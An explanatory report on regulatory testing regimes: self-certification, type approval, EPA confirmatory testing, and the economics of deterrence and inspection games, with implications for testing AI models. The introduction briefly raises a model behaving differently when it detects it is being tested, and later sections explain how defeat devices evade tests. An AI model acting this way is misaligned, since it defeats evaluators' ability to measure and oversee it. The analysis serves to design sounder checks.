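# Independent confirmatory testing and manufacturer self-certification: which designs reduce gaming, and what they imply for testing AI models

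## What is the difference between self-certification, type approval and confirmatory testing?

Governments decide how much pollution a car may emit, how hard a crash may press on a test dummy's chest and what loads an aircraft must survive. Someone then has to check, usually by testing, whether a product meets these requirements. The manufacturer knows the product best and has to test it anyway, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Regulators can accept the manufacturer's results, test the product themselves or hand the job to a third party, and most systems mix these approaches. The more a regulator relies on the manufacturer, the more it has to worry about gaming. Gaming, which may be legal or illegal, means improving a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure.

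The same question now arises for AI models. Developers run many of the tests for dangerous abilities themselves, and a model's score can oblige its developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Developers therefore have the same reasons as carmakers to prefer a favourable result. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### The basic arrangements

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and sells it without prior government approval. The United States regulates vehicle safety this way. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires a carmaker to certify each vehicle to the dealer at delivery and to fix a permanent label to the vehicle. The carmaker may not issue the certificate if, exercising "reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The National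 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces the safety standards but approves nothing in advance, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025).

A carmaker does not have to run the official tests to certify a car. NHTSA (2020) accepted simulations or engineering analyses as a basis for certifying, provided that the manufacturer took reasonable care to establish that the car would pass if the agency tested it. In 2016 the agency had told Google that nobody could validly certify a car that the agency had no means of testing, such as one with no steering wheel for the test machine to turn. NHTSA withdrew that view in 2020, so a manufacturer acting in good faith could certify a car even if the agency could not run its own test on it.

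Under type approval, a government authority must approve a product's design, or type, before the product can be sold. The authority bases its decision on tests that it, or a laboratory it has designated, runs or witnesses. In the European Union, a carmaker with a new model applies to an approval authority in one member state, and the other states must then admit the model. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which governs this process, calls the designated laboratory a technical service. The manufacturer itself issues a "certificate of conformity" for each car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type. Type approval therefore includes some self-certification, which somebody also has to check.

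A confirmatory test is a regulator's repeat of a test whose result the manufacturer has already submitted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses such tests for vehicle emissions: it can call in a car that the manufacturer has already tested and measure the exhaust again. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, the new result becomes the official one, and the manufacturer's own figure no longer counts towards compliance. (The rule applies the same word to repeats that the manufacturer runs at its own site when the EPA declines to test, which is a much weaker check.)

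Confirmatory testing can only supplement a regime such as self-certification or type approval. US emissions control resembles European type approval in its timing, because no carmaker may sell a new model in the United States until the EPA has issued a certificate for it. It is closer to US vehicle safety regulation in who does the measuring, because manufacturers run most of the tests, which is why people often classify it as self-certification.

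With delegated certification, the regulator authorises the manufacturer's own staff to make findings on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, does this through Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* gives the example of an aircraft manufacturer approving design changes to its own products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* defines the unit that does this work as two or more people inside the company, and the company must keep other duties from interfering with the work. The FAA still makes the final decision on an entirely new aircraft. According to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the company's unit finds that the design complies and submits the data, then the FAA reviews that work and, if it agrees, issues the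 certificate.

Any of these can be combined with market surveillance, which means checking products already on sale or in use. European law requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and never fewer than five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must run at least 50 tests, at least ten of which must cover emissions.

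### The choices behind the labels

The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, has summed up type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the American system as "trust-but verify". Neither label fits well, because the EPA decides before sale and European authorities now also test afterwards. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* says self-certification spares manufacturers the cost and delay of government-mandated tests, which lets them bring safety improvements to market quickly. This argument is about timing and leaves open who should test cars once they are on sale, and how.

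Each label combines several decisions that a regulator could make separately, including who runs the test and who picks the sample. The choice of who picks the sample gets less attention than it should. When the EPA calls in a certification vehicle, it gets a prototype that the manufacturer built. NHTSA buys its cars from dealerships so that it tests what a customer would get, then sends them to contract laboratories.

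Who pays matters because a tester may want to please its customer, though how the money reaches the tester probably matters as much as where it comes from. US carmakers help fund the EPA's compliance work through certification fees paid to the government, which is different from hiring a laboratory directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs its own checks at its own expense on vehicles it selects. If it hires a technical service, it is not allowed to use the one that performed the original approval test.

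Manufacturers usually know the test in advance, for good reasons. US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and NHTSA defends published procedures as a way to give manufacturers notice and get consistent results across laboratories. A regulator needs both if it wants a recall to survive in court. But manufacturers can also learn from a published procedure exactly which conditions matter for the test and which do not. A regulator can reduce this problem by withholding the test date or its choice of car while keeping the procedure public.

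The remaining choices are whether to test before or after sale, and what follows a failure. Before sale, the regulator's strongest power is to withhold permission. European rules also bar a manufacturer from taking a type that one authority has refused to an authority in another member state. After sale, the regulator can use recalls and fines, but the manufacturer has more opportunity to argue. When a car fails an NHTSA test, the agency opens an investigation in which the manufacturer may inspect the car, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff before the agency presses for a recall.

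| Choice | US emissions | US vehicle safety | European type approval | US aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | Manufacturer; EPA repeats some | Manufacturer, by any reasonable method; later, NHTSA's contract laboratories | Authority or technical service; later, national authorities and the Commission | Manufacturer, with its delegated staff making findings for the FAA |
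| Who picks the sample? | Manufacturer builds the prototypes and EPA may call in any; EPA selects used cars | NHTSA, from dealers | Manufacturer presents the vehicle for approval; authorities choose for later checks | Manufacturer builds the test aircraft |
| Who pays? | Manufacturer for its own tests, plus fees; EPA for its tests of used cars | Manufacturer for its own evidence; NHTSA for its checks | Manufacturer for approval; public bodies for later checks | Manufacturer, which employs the delegated staff |
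| Does the manufacturer know the test in advance? | Yes, standard test cycles; EPA can vary some settings | Yes, published procedures | Yes for approval; later checks include tests on the road | Yes, under procedures the FAA has approved |
| Before or after sale? | Both | Government tests come after certification | Both | Mainly before; the manufacturer must report later problems |
| What follows a failure? | Retest, then no certificate; after sale, recall and fines | Investigation, recall, legal action | Refusal; after sale, free repairs, withdrawal or recall | No certificate; FAA may suspend or end the delegation |

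The table doesn't show differences in scale. The EPA put its confirmatory testing at 10% to 15% of the vehicle groups it certifies, while the European minimum is one car in every 40,000 registered. These rates aren't directly comparable because the EPA's is a share of designs and the European one is a share of registrations, and one test can represent a design that sells in the hundreds of thousands.

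### Four ways to game a result

The crudest way for a manufacturer to cheat is to report a figure that its test did not produce, or a test that it never ran. A confirmatory test is well suited to catching this, because repeating an honestly reported test on the same vehicle should give roughly the same number. Inspecting the laboratory and its records also works. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017), from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, credits the EPA's early reviews and factory audits with deterring fraudulent reports.

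A manufacturer can also report truthful results from an unrepresentative test specimen. He and Jin describe the certification prototype as a high-quality, handmade vehicle that may differ considerably from production vehicles. They attribute the EPA's early faith in prototypes partly to leaders who came from aerospace, where, they say, the prototype and the product are the same. Re-testing the prototype just confirms the flattering result, so the regulator has to take its specimen from production, as NHTSA does at the dealership. From the 1970s, the EPA sent engineers to assembly plants without notice to have new cars tested, and a plant that failed had to stop production within ten days.

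A third possibility is that the manufacturer legally exploits loose test rules. It tests an ordinary car and reports the results truthfully, but makes every choice the rules leave open in its own favour. It might pick the most favourable gear-change schedule, or favourable load settings for the dynamometer, the set of rollers on which the car runs in the laboratory. A regulator that repeats the test under the same rules will get the same result. A different kind of measurement, such as an on-road test in traffic with portable equipment, can reveal the gap between laboratory and on-road results, but closing it requires rewriting the rules.

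US emissions law has accumulated fixes of this sort. Before a confirmatory test, the EPA may reset certain adjustable engine parts anywhere within their physical range, so a manufacturer gains little by submitting a car adjusted to the one setting at which it runs clean. If a manufacturer tests the same vehicle several times before submitting it, the last result counts, so the manufacturer can't pick the best one, though it can presumably stop testing after a good run. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids manufacturers from knowingly testing a heavy-duty engine on a cycle meant for another kind of vehicle.

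The hardest case is a product that behaves differently when tested. In cars, this is done with a defeat device, a design feature that makes emission controls work less well in normal driving than in the test, without a permitted reason. Volkswagen's diesel software, exposed in 2015, is the famous example. With such a device, the manufacturer's report can be true, the test car can come straight from a dealer, and the government's laboratory can still reproduce the manufacturer's figure, because the car detects the government's test as well. A test that the product does not detect, or an examination of its workings, could catch it. He and Jin recommend combining on-road tests with altered laboratory cycles and checks of the car's self-diagnosis system. European authorities may demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms at approval and afterwards.

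There is no sharp line between taking advantage of loose rules and using a defeat device. If a manufacturer designs a pollution control that works only in the narrow conditions of the laboratory, whether it counts as a defeat device or merely a design that fits the test depends on which reasons the law permits for turning the control down. Lawyers can dispute that for years. The distinction matters less to a regulator choosing its checks, because repeating the standard test will miss the problem in both cases.

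### Honest error and bad tests

A mismatch between two results does not prove gaming. Blubaugh, an EPA official, reported in a presentation that the agency made 91 field inspections between 2014 and 2017 across the industries it regulates. Inspectors found faulty measurement software, poor calibration, missing records and test fuel that did not meet specifications. Any of these could hide deliberate cheating, but carelessness can also cause them. Regulators can roughly distinguish the two by the direction of the errors, because honest errors should sometimes make a product look worse than it is, whereas gaming nearly always makes it look better. A regulator needs several comparisons for the same manufacturer to see this pattern.

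The EPA's rule treats mismatched equipment or procedures separately from doubts about particular data. If the manufacturer's equipment or procedures do not agree with the agency's, the EPA accepts none of its data for certification until the cause is found and the manufacturer shows that its data are valid. The EPA does not have to accuse the manufacturer of anything to do this. If the EPA has a reasonable basis to believe that particular data are inaccurate, or that the manufacturer broke the rules in obtaining them, it may refuse those data pending a retest or further information.

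A test can also be run honestly and still measure the wrong thing. According to He and Jin, carmakers once had to show that emission controls would last by driving a car around a track day and night for 50,000 miles, measuring its emissions every 5,000 miles and extending the trend line to 100,000. The driving cycle dated from before catalytic converters and rarely got the converter as hot as high-speed or heavily loaded driving does, so the predictions were usually far below what ageing cars emitted on real roads. In the first 10 to 15 years of the programme, the EPA recalled more than 30% of the cars made, many of them because parts wore out or failed. Repeating the test on the same track would have reproduced the error. The agency eventually let manufacturers devise their own durability procedures, provided they tested customers' cars to verify the predictions.

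## When does the threat of a re-test deter cheating?

Economists usually assume that a firm decides whether to break a rule by comparing what it gains with what it expects to lose. Gary Becker formalized this in 1968. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) starts with the simplest case, in which the authorities catch everyone, so a person commits a harmful act only if the gain exceeds the fine. Regulators who re-test products catch only some cheats, so a firm will multiply the penalty by the chance of having to pay it.

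That chance has two parts, because the regulator must first pick the product and then notice what is wrong with it. Let G be the firm's gain from cheating, p the chance that the regulator checks the product, d the chance that the check detects the cheat, and F the whole penalty, including recall costs and lost sales as well as fines. Cheating pays if

G > p × d × F

Suppose the regulator re-tests 15% of products (p = 0.15), the top of the range the EPA has given for its confirmatory tests. If a re-test catches cheating 90% of the time (d = 0.9) and the penalty is $100 million (F), a firm that cheats has a 13.5% chance of paying, for an expected penalty of $13.5 million. That is enough to deter a firm that would save $10 million by cheating, but not one that would save $20 million. To deter the second firm, the regulator would have to re-test about 22% of products or raise the penalty to about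 $148 million.

Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives several reasons why raising the penalty deters cheating only up to a point, even though threatening a penalty costs much less than testing. Statutes cap many fines, severe penalties that are rarely imposed can look capricious, and no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large companies have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A flat penalty also does nothing to limit the size of the offence. If a carmaker faces the same recall for exceeding a limit by 10% as for exceeding it tenfold, the recall gives it no reason to stop at 10%.

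### When the check cannot see the cheat

Now suppose the product has a defeat device that recognises the test, so d = 0. The expected penalty is then 0.15 × 0 × $100 million = $0. It stays at zero even if the regulator tests every product on the market (p = 1) or raises the fine. But if the regulator tested only 5% of products, using a different method that caught the cheat 60% of the time, the expected penalty would be $3 million.

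Firms have some control over d. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, models a firm that can spend money to make violations harder to find, and concludes that more frequent inspections may worsen the firm's environmental performance. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating gains a firm $10 million and that a $5 million device would hide the cheating completely. If the regulator checks 2% of products, cheating openly carries an expected penalty of $1.8 million, so the device isn't worth buying. If it checks 15%, cheating openly loses money but cheating with the device still makes $5 million, so the firm buys the device and the regulator never catches it.

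More thorough inspections have the opposite effect in Heyes's model, because they make money spent on hiding less effective. He advises inspecting less often and more thoroughly than would be best in models with a fixed d, particularly in industries where hiding is easy. The tester's incentives also matter, because d falls if the tester has reasons to overlook a problem. Experimenters have studied this among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

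### Unpredictable inspectors

Deterrence also depends on how the regulator spreads its checks over time. If it draws each product line at random with 10% probability a year, a line has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of going six years without being drawn. If each check catches a cheat only 90% of the time (d = 0.9), the chance of cheating for six years without being caught rises to about 57%. A firm that expects to replace the product after six years is therefore more likely than not to escape detection. It may still decide against cheating, because a 43% chance of losing $100 million could outweigh six years of gains.

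A regulator with the same budget could instead check every line once every ten years on a fixed schedule. This would cover more lines over a decade than the random draw, but each manufacturer would know in which nine years a given line would not be checked.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when governments wanted ways to verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the results. In the basic game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and a firm decides whether to comply. The inspector would rather save the cost of a visit if the firm is sure to comply, but the firm would rather cheat if the inspector is sure to stay away. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side always wants to change its choice. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at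 random, with some inspection and some cheating.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) calculates how often inspectors should check tickets on public transport in Munich. The share of passengers they check should equal the fare divided by the fine, so that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is one passenger in 20. The share of passengers who dodge then settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine, so if a check costs €1, one passenger in 60 dodges. Munich's actual rate of checks roughly matched the formula, so fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

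When an inspector has a limited number of visits, the firm can count them and knows it is safe after the last one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) calculates how to spread the visits in this situation. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty as large as the gain from a single violation, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with 1/4 and in the third with 1/2. The higher probability in the last period maintains the threat of inspection. If the inspector can publicly commit to these probabilities, the firm does best to obey the law as long as an inspection remains. A regulator can therefore publish the probabilities if it keeps the periods drawn secret.

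Actual inspection regimes can fall well short of this. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, describe inspections of US paper mills in the 1980s and 1990s as partly predictable. Inspectors had to discuss their plan with the mill's management beforehand. After a Supreme Court ruling, the EPA had to choose plants by neutral criteria such as location and time since the last visit, and could not choose them purely at random. A mill that had just been inspected could presumably relax for a while.

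### Random and targeted selection

Regulators can usually tell firms apart, although the discussion so far has assumed that they can't. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should concentrate on the areas where firms gain most from cheating, and that cheating will still be concentrated there. According to Firestone (2019), studies of environmental regulators find that previous violations, environmental damage and political factors all influence which firms are inspected.

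Targeting finds more violations per test. Suppose a regulator can test ten of 100 product lines, 20 of which look suspicious. Six of those 20 break the rules, as do four of the other 80. Ten random tests will find about one violation, while ten tests of suspicious lines will find about three. But if the regulator spends all ten tests on suspicious lines, p is zero for the other 80, and their makers can cheat without risking a penalty once they work out what counts as suspicious. If the regulator instead runs six targeted tests and four random ones among the other 80, each of those 80 lines has a 5% chance of being tested. With d and F as before, the expected penalty for cheating is then $4.5 million.

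Random tests also show how common cheating is, whereas the failure rate among targeted products mostly reflects how accurate the regulator's suspicions are. A careful cheat may also give no grounds for suspicion. A car with a defeat device, for example, has excellent results on file, so a regulator that targets poor results will not re-test it.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

The deterrence condition predicts more cheating than regulators seem to find. Many firms obey pollution rules even though inspections are infrequent and the expected fine is lower than the cost of complying. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects the first group rarely and fines it lightly, and inspects the second often and fines it heavily. If it catches a firm from the first group in a violation, it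 moves the firm to the second. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, turned this into a laboratory game with 114 students. The chance of inspection was 20% and the fine 50 experimental dollars in the lenient group, compared with 50% and 300 in the strict group. In one version, complying cost 200 per round, and players in the strict group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of release.

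A player in the strict group who considers only the current round should not comply, because the expected fine is only 150. Over many rounds, however, complying can be cheaper. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last, so a player who always cheats in the strict group can expect to pay 1,500 in fines. A player who complies there until released, and cheats only in the lenient group, can expect to pay about 877 in compliance costs and fines together. This advantage depends on the chance of release. If it falls from 90% to 10%, the second strategy costs about 1,737, which is more than always cheating.

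The best strategy in this version is to cheat in the lenient group and comply in the strict one. The students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, so their behavior shifted in the predicted direction but didn't match the theory exactly. A firm that followed the best strategy would spend only about 31% of its time in the strict group and break the rules the rest of the time. With small fines, Harrington's scheme produces more compliance than the simple condition allows, but at these settings firms cheat when their good records have placed them in the lenient group.

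Economists disagree about how much the mechanism explains. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that the result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* proposes instead that the EPA tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. Field data give Harrington some support. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills in which regulators inspected more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation. They also cite a Canadian study of petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

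### Do fines deter the neighbours?

If deterrence works through expectations, punishing one firm should deter others that hear about it. Shimshack and Ward tested this on 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill for a water-pollution violation, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for imposing fines, and the fined mill responded only slightly more than other mills in the state. The reputation effect shrank from 64% in the first year to about 27% in the second. An additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine, and formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

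A second study, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007), covered 251 mills over 14 years. After regulators fined one mill, average discharges at other mills in the same state fell by about 6% for oxygen-depleting waste and 8% for suspended solids. The regulators imposed only 39 such fines, averaging about $32,700.

These results apply only partly to product testing. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so the regulator could see a violation without visiting. In the deterrence condition, d was already high, and the fines changed what mills believed about the other terms. The findings also depend on the reports being honest. Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector on site and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that this comparison would miss a mill that quickly cut its discharges whenever an inspector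 came, much as a defeat device cuts emissions during a test.

### False accusations and missed violations

No measurement is exact, so a regulator has to decide how far over the limit a result must be before it counts as a failure. A stricter rule fails more legal products (false positives) but passes fewer illegal ones (false negatives). Suppose the limit is 100 and results scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The table compares a car exactly at the limit, which is legal, with one 10% over it.

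| Rule | Legal car fails | Illegal car passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test, failure above 100 | 50% | 2% |
| One test, failure above 105 | 16% | 16% |
| Same, but a car that fails gets a second test and needs to pass only that | 3% | 29% |
| Average of four tests, failure above 105 | 2% | 2% |

A tolerance of 5 protects honest firms but lets more cheats through, and a second chance after a failure adds to both effects. A firm that knows about the tolerance may also treat 105 as the real limit. Averaging several tests reduces both false failures and false passes, but it costs more and works only if the errors are independent. Four tests on the same badly calibrated machine will all be wrong in the same way.

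False positives are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. If honest firms fail a check with probability a and pay the same penalty, the extra cost of cheating is only p × (d − a) × F. With a = 0.1, the $13.5 million in the earlier example falls to $12 million. If every product failed, a firm would gain nothing by being honest. Avenhaus finds that the inspector's best strategy is to announce a test just strict enough to make cheating unprofitable and accept the resulting false alarms. False positives do more damage when the penalty is permanent. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a variant of Harrington's scheme with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. If there are any false positives, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period.

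Firms protect themselves by keeping a compliance margin, which is the distance between a test result and the legal limit. In the example, a car with a true value of 90 fails a single strict test only 2% of the time. The paper mills kept very wide margins, releasing on average less than 40% of the oxygen-depleting waste their permits allowed and about 30% of the suspended solids. These margins were less excessive than they look because discharges varied a lot from month to month. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed.

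### What the condition leaves out

Firms must guess every term in the condition except perhaps G. They rarely know p or d, and the paper mills seem to have inferred them from what happened to their neighbours, so even diligent testing may deter nobody if firms don't hear about it. F is just as uncertain, because it includes lost sales and damaged relations with the regulator. A $32,700 fine seems too small to explain the mills' response by itself. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics put more weight on social norms and corporate culture, which would lead some firms to comply even when cheating pays.

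A violator that is caught can also fight the penalty. Heyes's survey describes models in which firms spend money on lawyers to reduce what they pay. A tougher standard or a larger fine makes lawyers a better investment, and in some of these models it leads to more pollution.

The condition also treats the firm as one person, although the people who decide to cheat seldom pay the fine. In the worked example, shareholders bear the expected $13.5 million. A manager who earns a bonus for launching a car on time, and who may leave before anyone re-tests it, could reasonably expect to lose almost nothing personally by cheating. One remedy is to punish individuals. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, observed that American environmental enforcers were increasingly penalising employees and corporate officers as well as firms. For the paper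 mills, a late or dirty discharge cost the company money, but an employee who knowingly falsified a report could go to jail.

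## How does the US Environmental Protection Agency check manufacturers' emissions results?

The EPA repeats some of the carmakers' emissions tests before a model goes on sale, and later borrows used cars from their owners to see how well the emission controls have lasted. In the 1970s it concentrated on prototypes and new cars. It has since shifted much of its effort to cars in use, and made the carmakers do most of that testing too.

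### From application to certificate

A carmaker first sorts its vehicles into test groups. The vehicles in a group have the same engine size and cylinder layout and similar emission controls, but they may be different models. The EPA's *2008 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2010) describes one General Motors group that covered both the Chevrolet HHR and Cobalt. The manufacturer tests only the version it expects to pollute most, according to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, an undated page on the reference site TransportPolicy.

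The manufacturer drives this worst-case car for 2,000 to 6,000 miles, then measures its exhaust on a dynamometer. The standard test cycles imitate city traffic, highway driving, hard acceleration, a hot day with the air conditioning on and a start at 20°F. The limits apply for the car's useful life, up to 150,000 miles under recent standards, so the manufacturer also ages a car or its parts and works out how much dirtier the exhaust gets. It adds this "deterioration factor" to the result for the nearly new car.

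Suppose the car emits 0.020 grams of smog-forming gases per mile when nearly new, and the ageing tests predict another 0.008 by the end of its life. The total of 0.028 is just within 0.030, one of the limits that manufacturers can choose under the standards that began in 2017. If the EPA re-tests this car, it checks only the 0.020, and the 0.008 remains the manufacturer's prediction until customers' cars are old enough to test.

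The manufacturer files its results electronically, and EPA staff decide whether to repeat the tests. The confirmatory-testing rule (40 CFR 86.1835-01) lets them require the manufacturer to submit any of its test vehicles. They choose some vehicle groups at random and target others, mostly for new technology or a new design, but sometimes for results close to the limit.

The EPA re-tested 15% of test groups in 2007, or about 64 of the 427 it certified, according to its *2007 Progress Report Vehicle and Engine Compliance Activities* (2008). TransportPolicy, using data from about the same time, gives the same rate and splits it into 10% of all groups chosen at random and 5% targeted. A group that raised no suspicion therefore had roughly a one-in-ten chance of a re-test. The EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a filing from about 2020, gives the range mentioned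 earlier, 10% to 15%, but as a share of manufacturers' tests rather than of test groups, so it doesn't show whether the rate has fallen.

The EPA runs the re-test at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the manufacturer may watch. In 2007 the EPA's list of confirmatory tests covered city driving, highway driving, hard acceleration and a shortened test for evaporating fuel. It left out the manufacturers' tests for air conditioning, cold weather and refuelling.

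If the car fails, the manufacturer may inspect it and gets one retest. Sometimes engineers trace the failure to a fault that production cars would not have, and they fix the test car before the retest. Many cars pass the retest, and the second result becomes official. After two valid failures, the EPA refuses the certificate. The manufacturer can then drop the model, or recalibrate the engine controls on every car it will build and apply again.

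The second chance reduces the EPA's accuracy only slightly if the two results are independent. With the measurement scatter assumed in the previous section and no tolerance above the limit, a car 10% over the limit would pass about 5% of the time instead of 2%, and a legal car exactly at the limit would fail 25% of the time instead of 50%. The repair between the tests is probably a bigger risk, because the manufacturer has an incentive to argue that only the test car had the fault.

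### What the re-tests found

The EPA's first two compliance reports count the results of test runs, including retests, for cars and light trucks, so a car with problems can be counted more than once.

| Test | Runs, model year 2007 | Failures | Runs, model year 2008 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 301 | 53 (18%) | 302 | 41 (14%) |
| Highway driving | 266 | 2 (1%) | 263 | 0 |
| High speed and hard acceleration | 122 | 14 (11%) | 123 | 6 (5%) |
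| Evaporating fuel | 29 | 2 (7%) | 36 | 3 (8%) |
| Total | 718 | 71 (10%) | 724 | 50 (7%) |

A failure rate of 14% to 18% on the main test is surprisingly high. Typical certification results are a third to a half of the limit, according to He and Jin, and ordinary measurement scatter would rarely push such a car over it. The failures presumably came from cars with emissions closer to the limit or from faulty test cars, and the EPA would have selected more of both by targeting its tests.

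Few failures led manufacturers to change the vehicle. The EPA also gives a total of 26 failed confirmatory tests for 2007, which doesn't match the 71 in its chart and may count cases rather than runs. Eight of the 26 led the manufacturer to recalibrate, including for the Hyundai Sonata and the Range Rover. In 2008 manufacturers made three recalibrations, for a Land Rover, two Dodge Ram pickups that shared a test group, and a Koenigsegg sports car. The re-tests were useful because each recalibration stopped a whole production run from exceeding the limit. The recalibrations don't show that anyone cheated, and the EPA attributed the 2007 cases to pre-production mistakes.

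Pass-or-fail counts are also a poor way to look for gaming. If a manufacturer reports emissions at 40% of the limit and the EPA measures 80%, the car still passes, so the count leaves out a gap that an investigator would want to know about. The 2007 report does compare the manufacturers' measurements with the EPA's for four farm and construction engines, and they agreed well.

Re-tests went much worse for lawn and garden engines. The EPA counted ten test orders for the 2008 model year but listed only nine engine families. Of those nine, four passed and two failed. The makers of the other three never presented an engine. One did not apply for a certificate, and two cancelled their US production. All seven farm and construction engines passed, but their designs had not changed from earlier years.

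The three withdrawals might be the clearest sign of deterrence in these figures if the makers expected to fail, but they may equally have withdrawn for commercial reasons. Nine or ten families is a tiny sample from a category in which the EPA issued 1,063 certificates that year. If the agency picked suspicious families, the failure rate for the whole industry was lower. Still, the contrast with cars suggests that the EPA finds the most failures when re-testing is new to an industry, as it was for off-road engines, which the agency had begun re-testing only in 2006.

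The EPA is slow to publish these counts. Its *Compliance Activity Reports for Vehicles and Engines* page, last updated in March 2025, lists five reports. The latest came out in April 2019 and covers model years 2014 to 2017.

### Audits on the assembly line

In the mid-1970s the EPA found that some production cars exceeded the limits even though their prototypes had passed, so it began Selective Enforcement Audits, the unannounced visits to assembly plants described earlier. The manufacturer paid for the tests. If it failed, it had to stop production, find the fault, pass another audit and recall the affected cars. The agency audited models it suspected because testing a fixed share of all output would have cost the industry more.

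Manufacturers responded by testing their own production vehicles. They were soon testing about 100 times as many vehicles as the EPA audited, according to TransportPolicy, which doesn't give the underlying counts. Manufacturers tested thousands of cars a year, according to He and Jin. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were failing few audits, and in 1981 the EPA cut back its audits and relied more on the companies' testing. It later stopped auditing cars except where it suspected fraud or improper testing.

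This is fairly good evidence of deterrence. No rule required the extra testing, it cost money, and it began soon after the audits did. Failures also became rare even though the agency had picked models that looked likely to fail. A small chance of an audit could be enough to deter manufacturers, because a standard test on a production car was likely to detect excess emissions (a high d in the deterrence condition) and a stopped assembly line was a very large penalty (a high F).

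But there was no comparison group of unaudited factories, and carmakers were learning to build catalytic converters and engine controls in the same years. Failures stayed rare after the EPA cut back the audits in 1981. If the audits alone had kept manufacturers careful, we would expect some failures to return, unless the growing threat of recalls kept them careful instead. The extra testing shows that companies worked harder to find production faults, most of which were presumably honest mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they gave up gaming.

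The improvement was also limited to the exhaust of new cars, which was all the audits measured. A manufacturer could pass every audit with a part that would fail at 40,000 miles. Many of the early recalls described above, from roughly the same period, were for emission controls that wore out.

### Testing cars in use

To find such parts, the EPA had to test cars that people had been driving. Its contractor usually borrows two- or three-year-old cars from owners in southeast Michigan, who get a loan car and about $20 a day. In the early years, manufacturers could dismiss a bad result by blaming the owner for poor maintenance, so the EPA added a second stage, usually with ten cars whose maintenance it had checked. If more than two of these fail, the manufacturer risks a recall.

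The EPA usually only has to threaten a recall. Early disputes often went to court, and judges upheld recalls based on sound data. Since the 1990s, manufacturers have carried out most recalls voluntarily. In 2007, voluntary emissions recalls covered more than 2.5 million vehicles. A recall can cost millions of dollars, and the maximum fine in 2017 was $45,268 per vehicle.

In 2007 the EPA tested 142 used vehicles from 47 groups. Nine vehicles from five groups failed, and one group did badly enough to need further investigation. In 2008 the only group that needed further investigation covered the Volkswagen Golf and Jetta. These cars predated the diesels in the later emissions scandal. The programme was bigger in the 1980s, when it averaged more than 600 tests a year.

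Manufacturers switched to their own durability procedures under a 1999 reform called CAP 2000. The EPA estimated that the reform could cut the number of durability demonstrations by as much as 75%. In return, manufacturers had to test customers' cars at around 10,000 miles and again at 50,000 or more. They ran about 2,000 of these tests in 2007, with one to five cars from each test group.

The arrangement gives the EPA far more data than it could afford to collect, but the companies that would have to pay for a recall are again doing the measuring. The published results contain no obvious sign that they abused this role. In the manufacturers' city-driving tests, 4% to 6% of the high-mileage cars from model years 2000 to 2003 failed. That is close to the 6% that failed in the EPA's own 2007 programme, although the agency tested younger cars and chose some of them because it suspected a problem.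 California's regulator, which adopted the same rules, also audited the manufacturers and the private laboratories they used.

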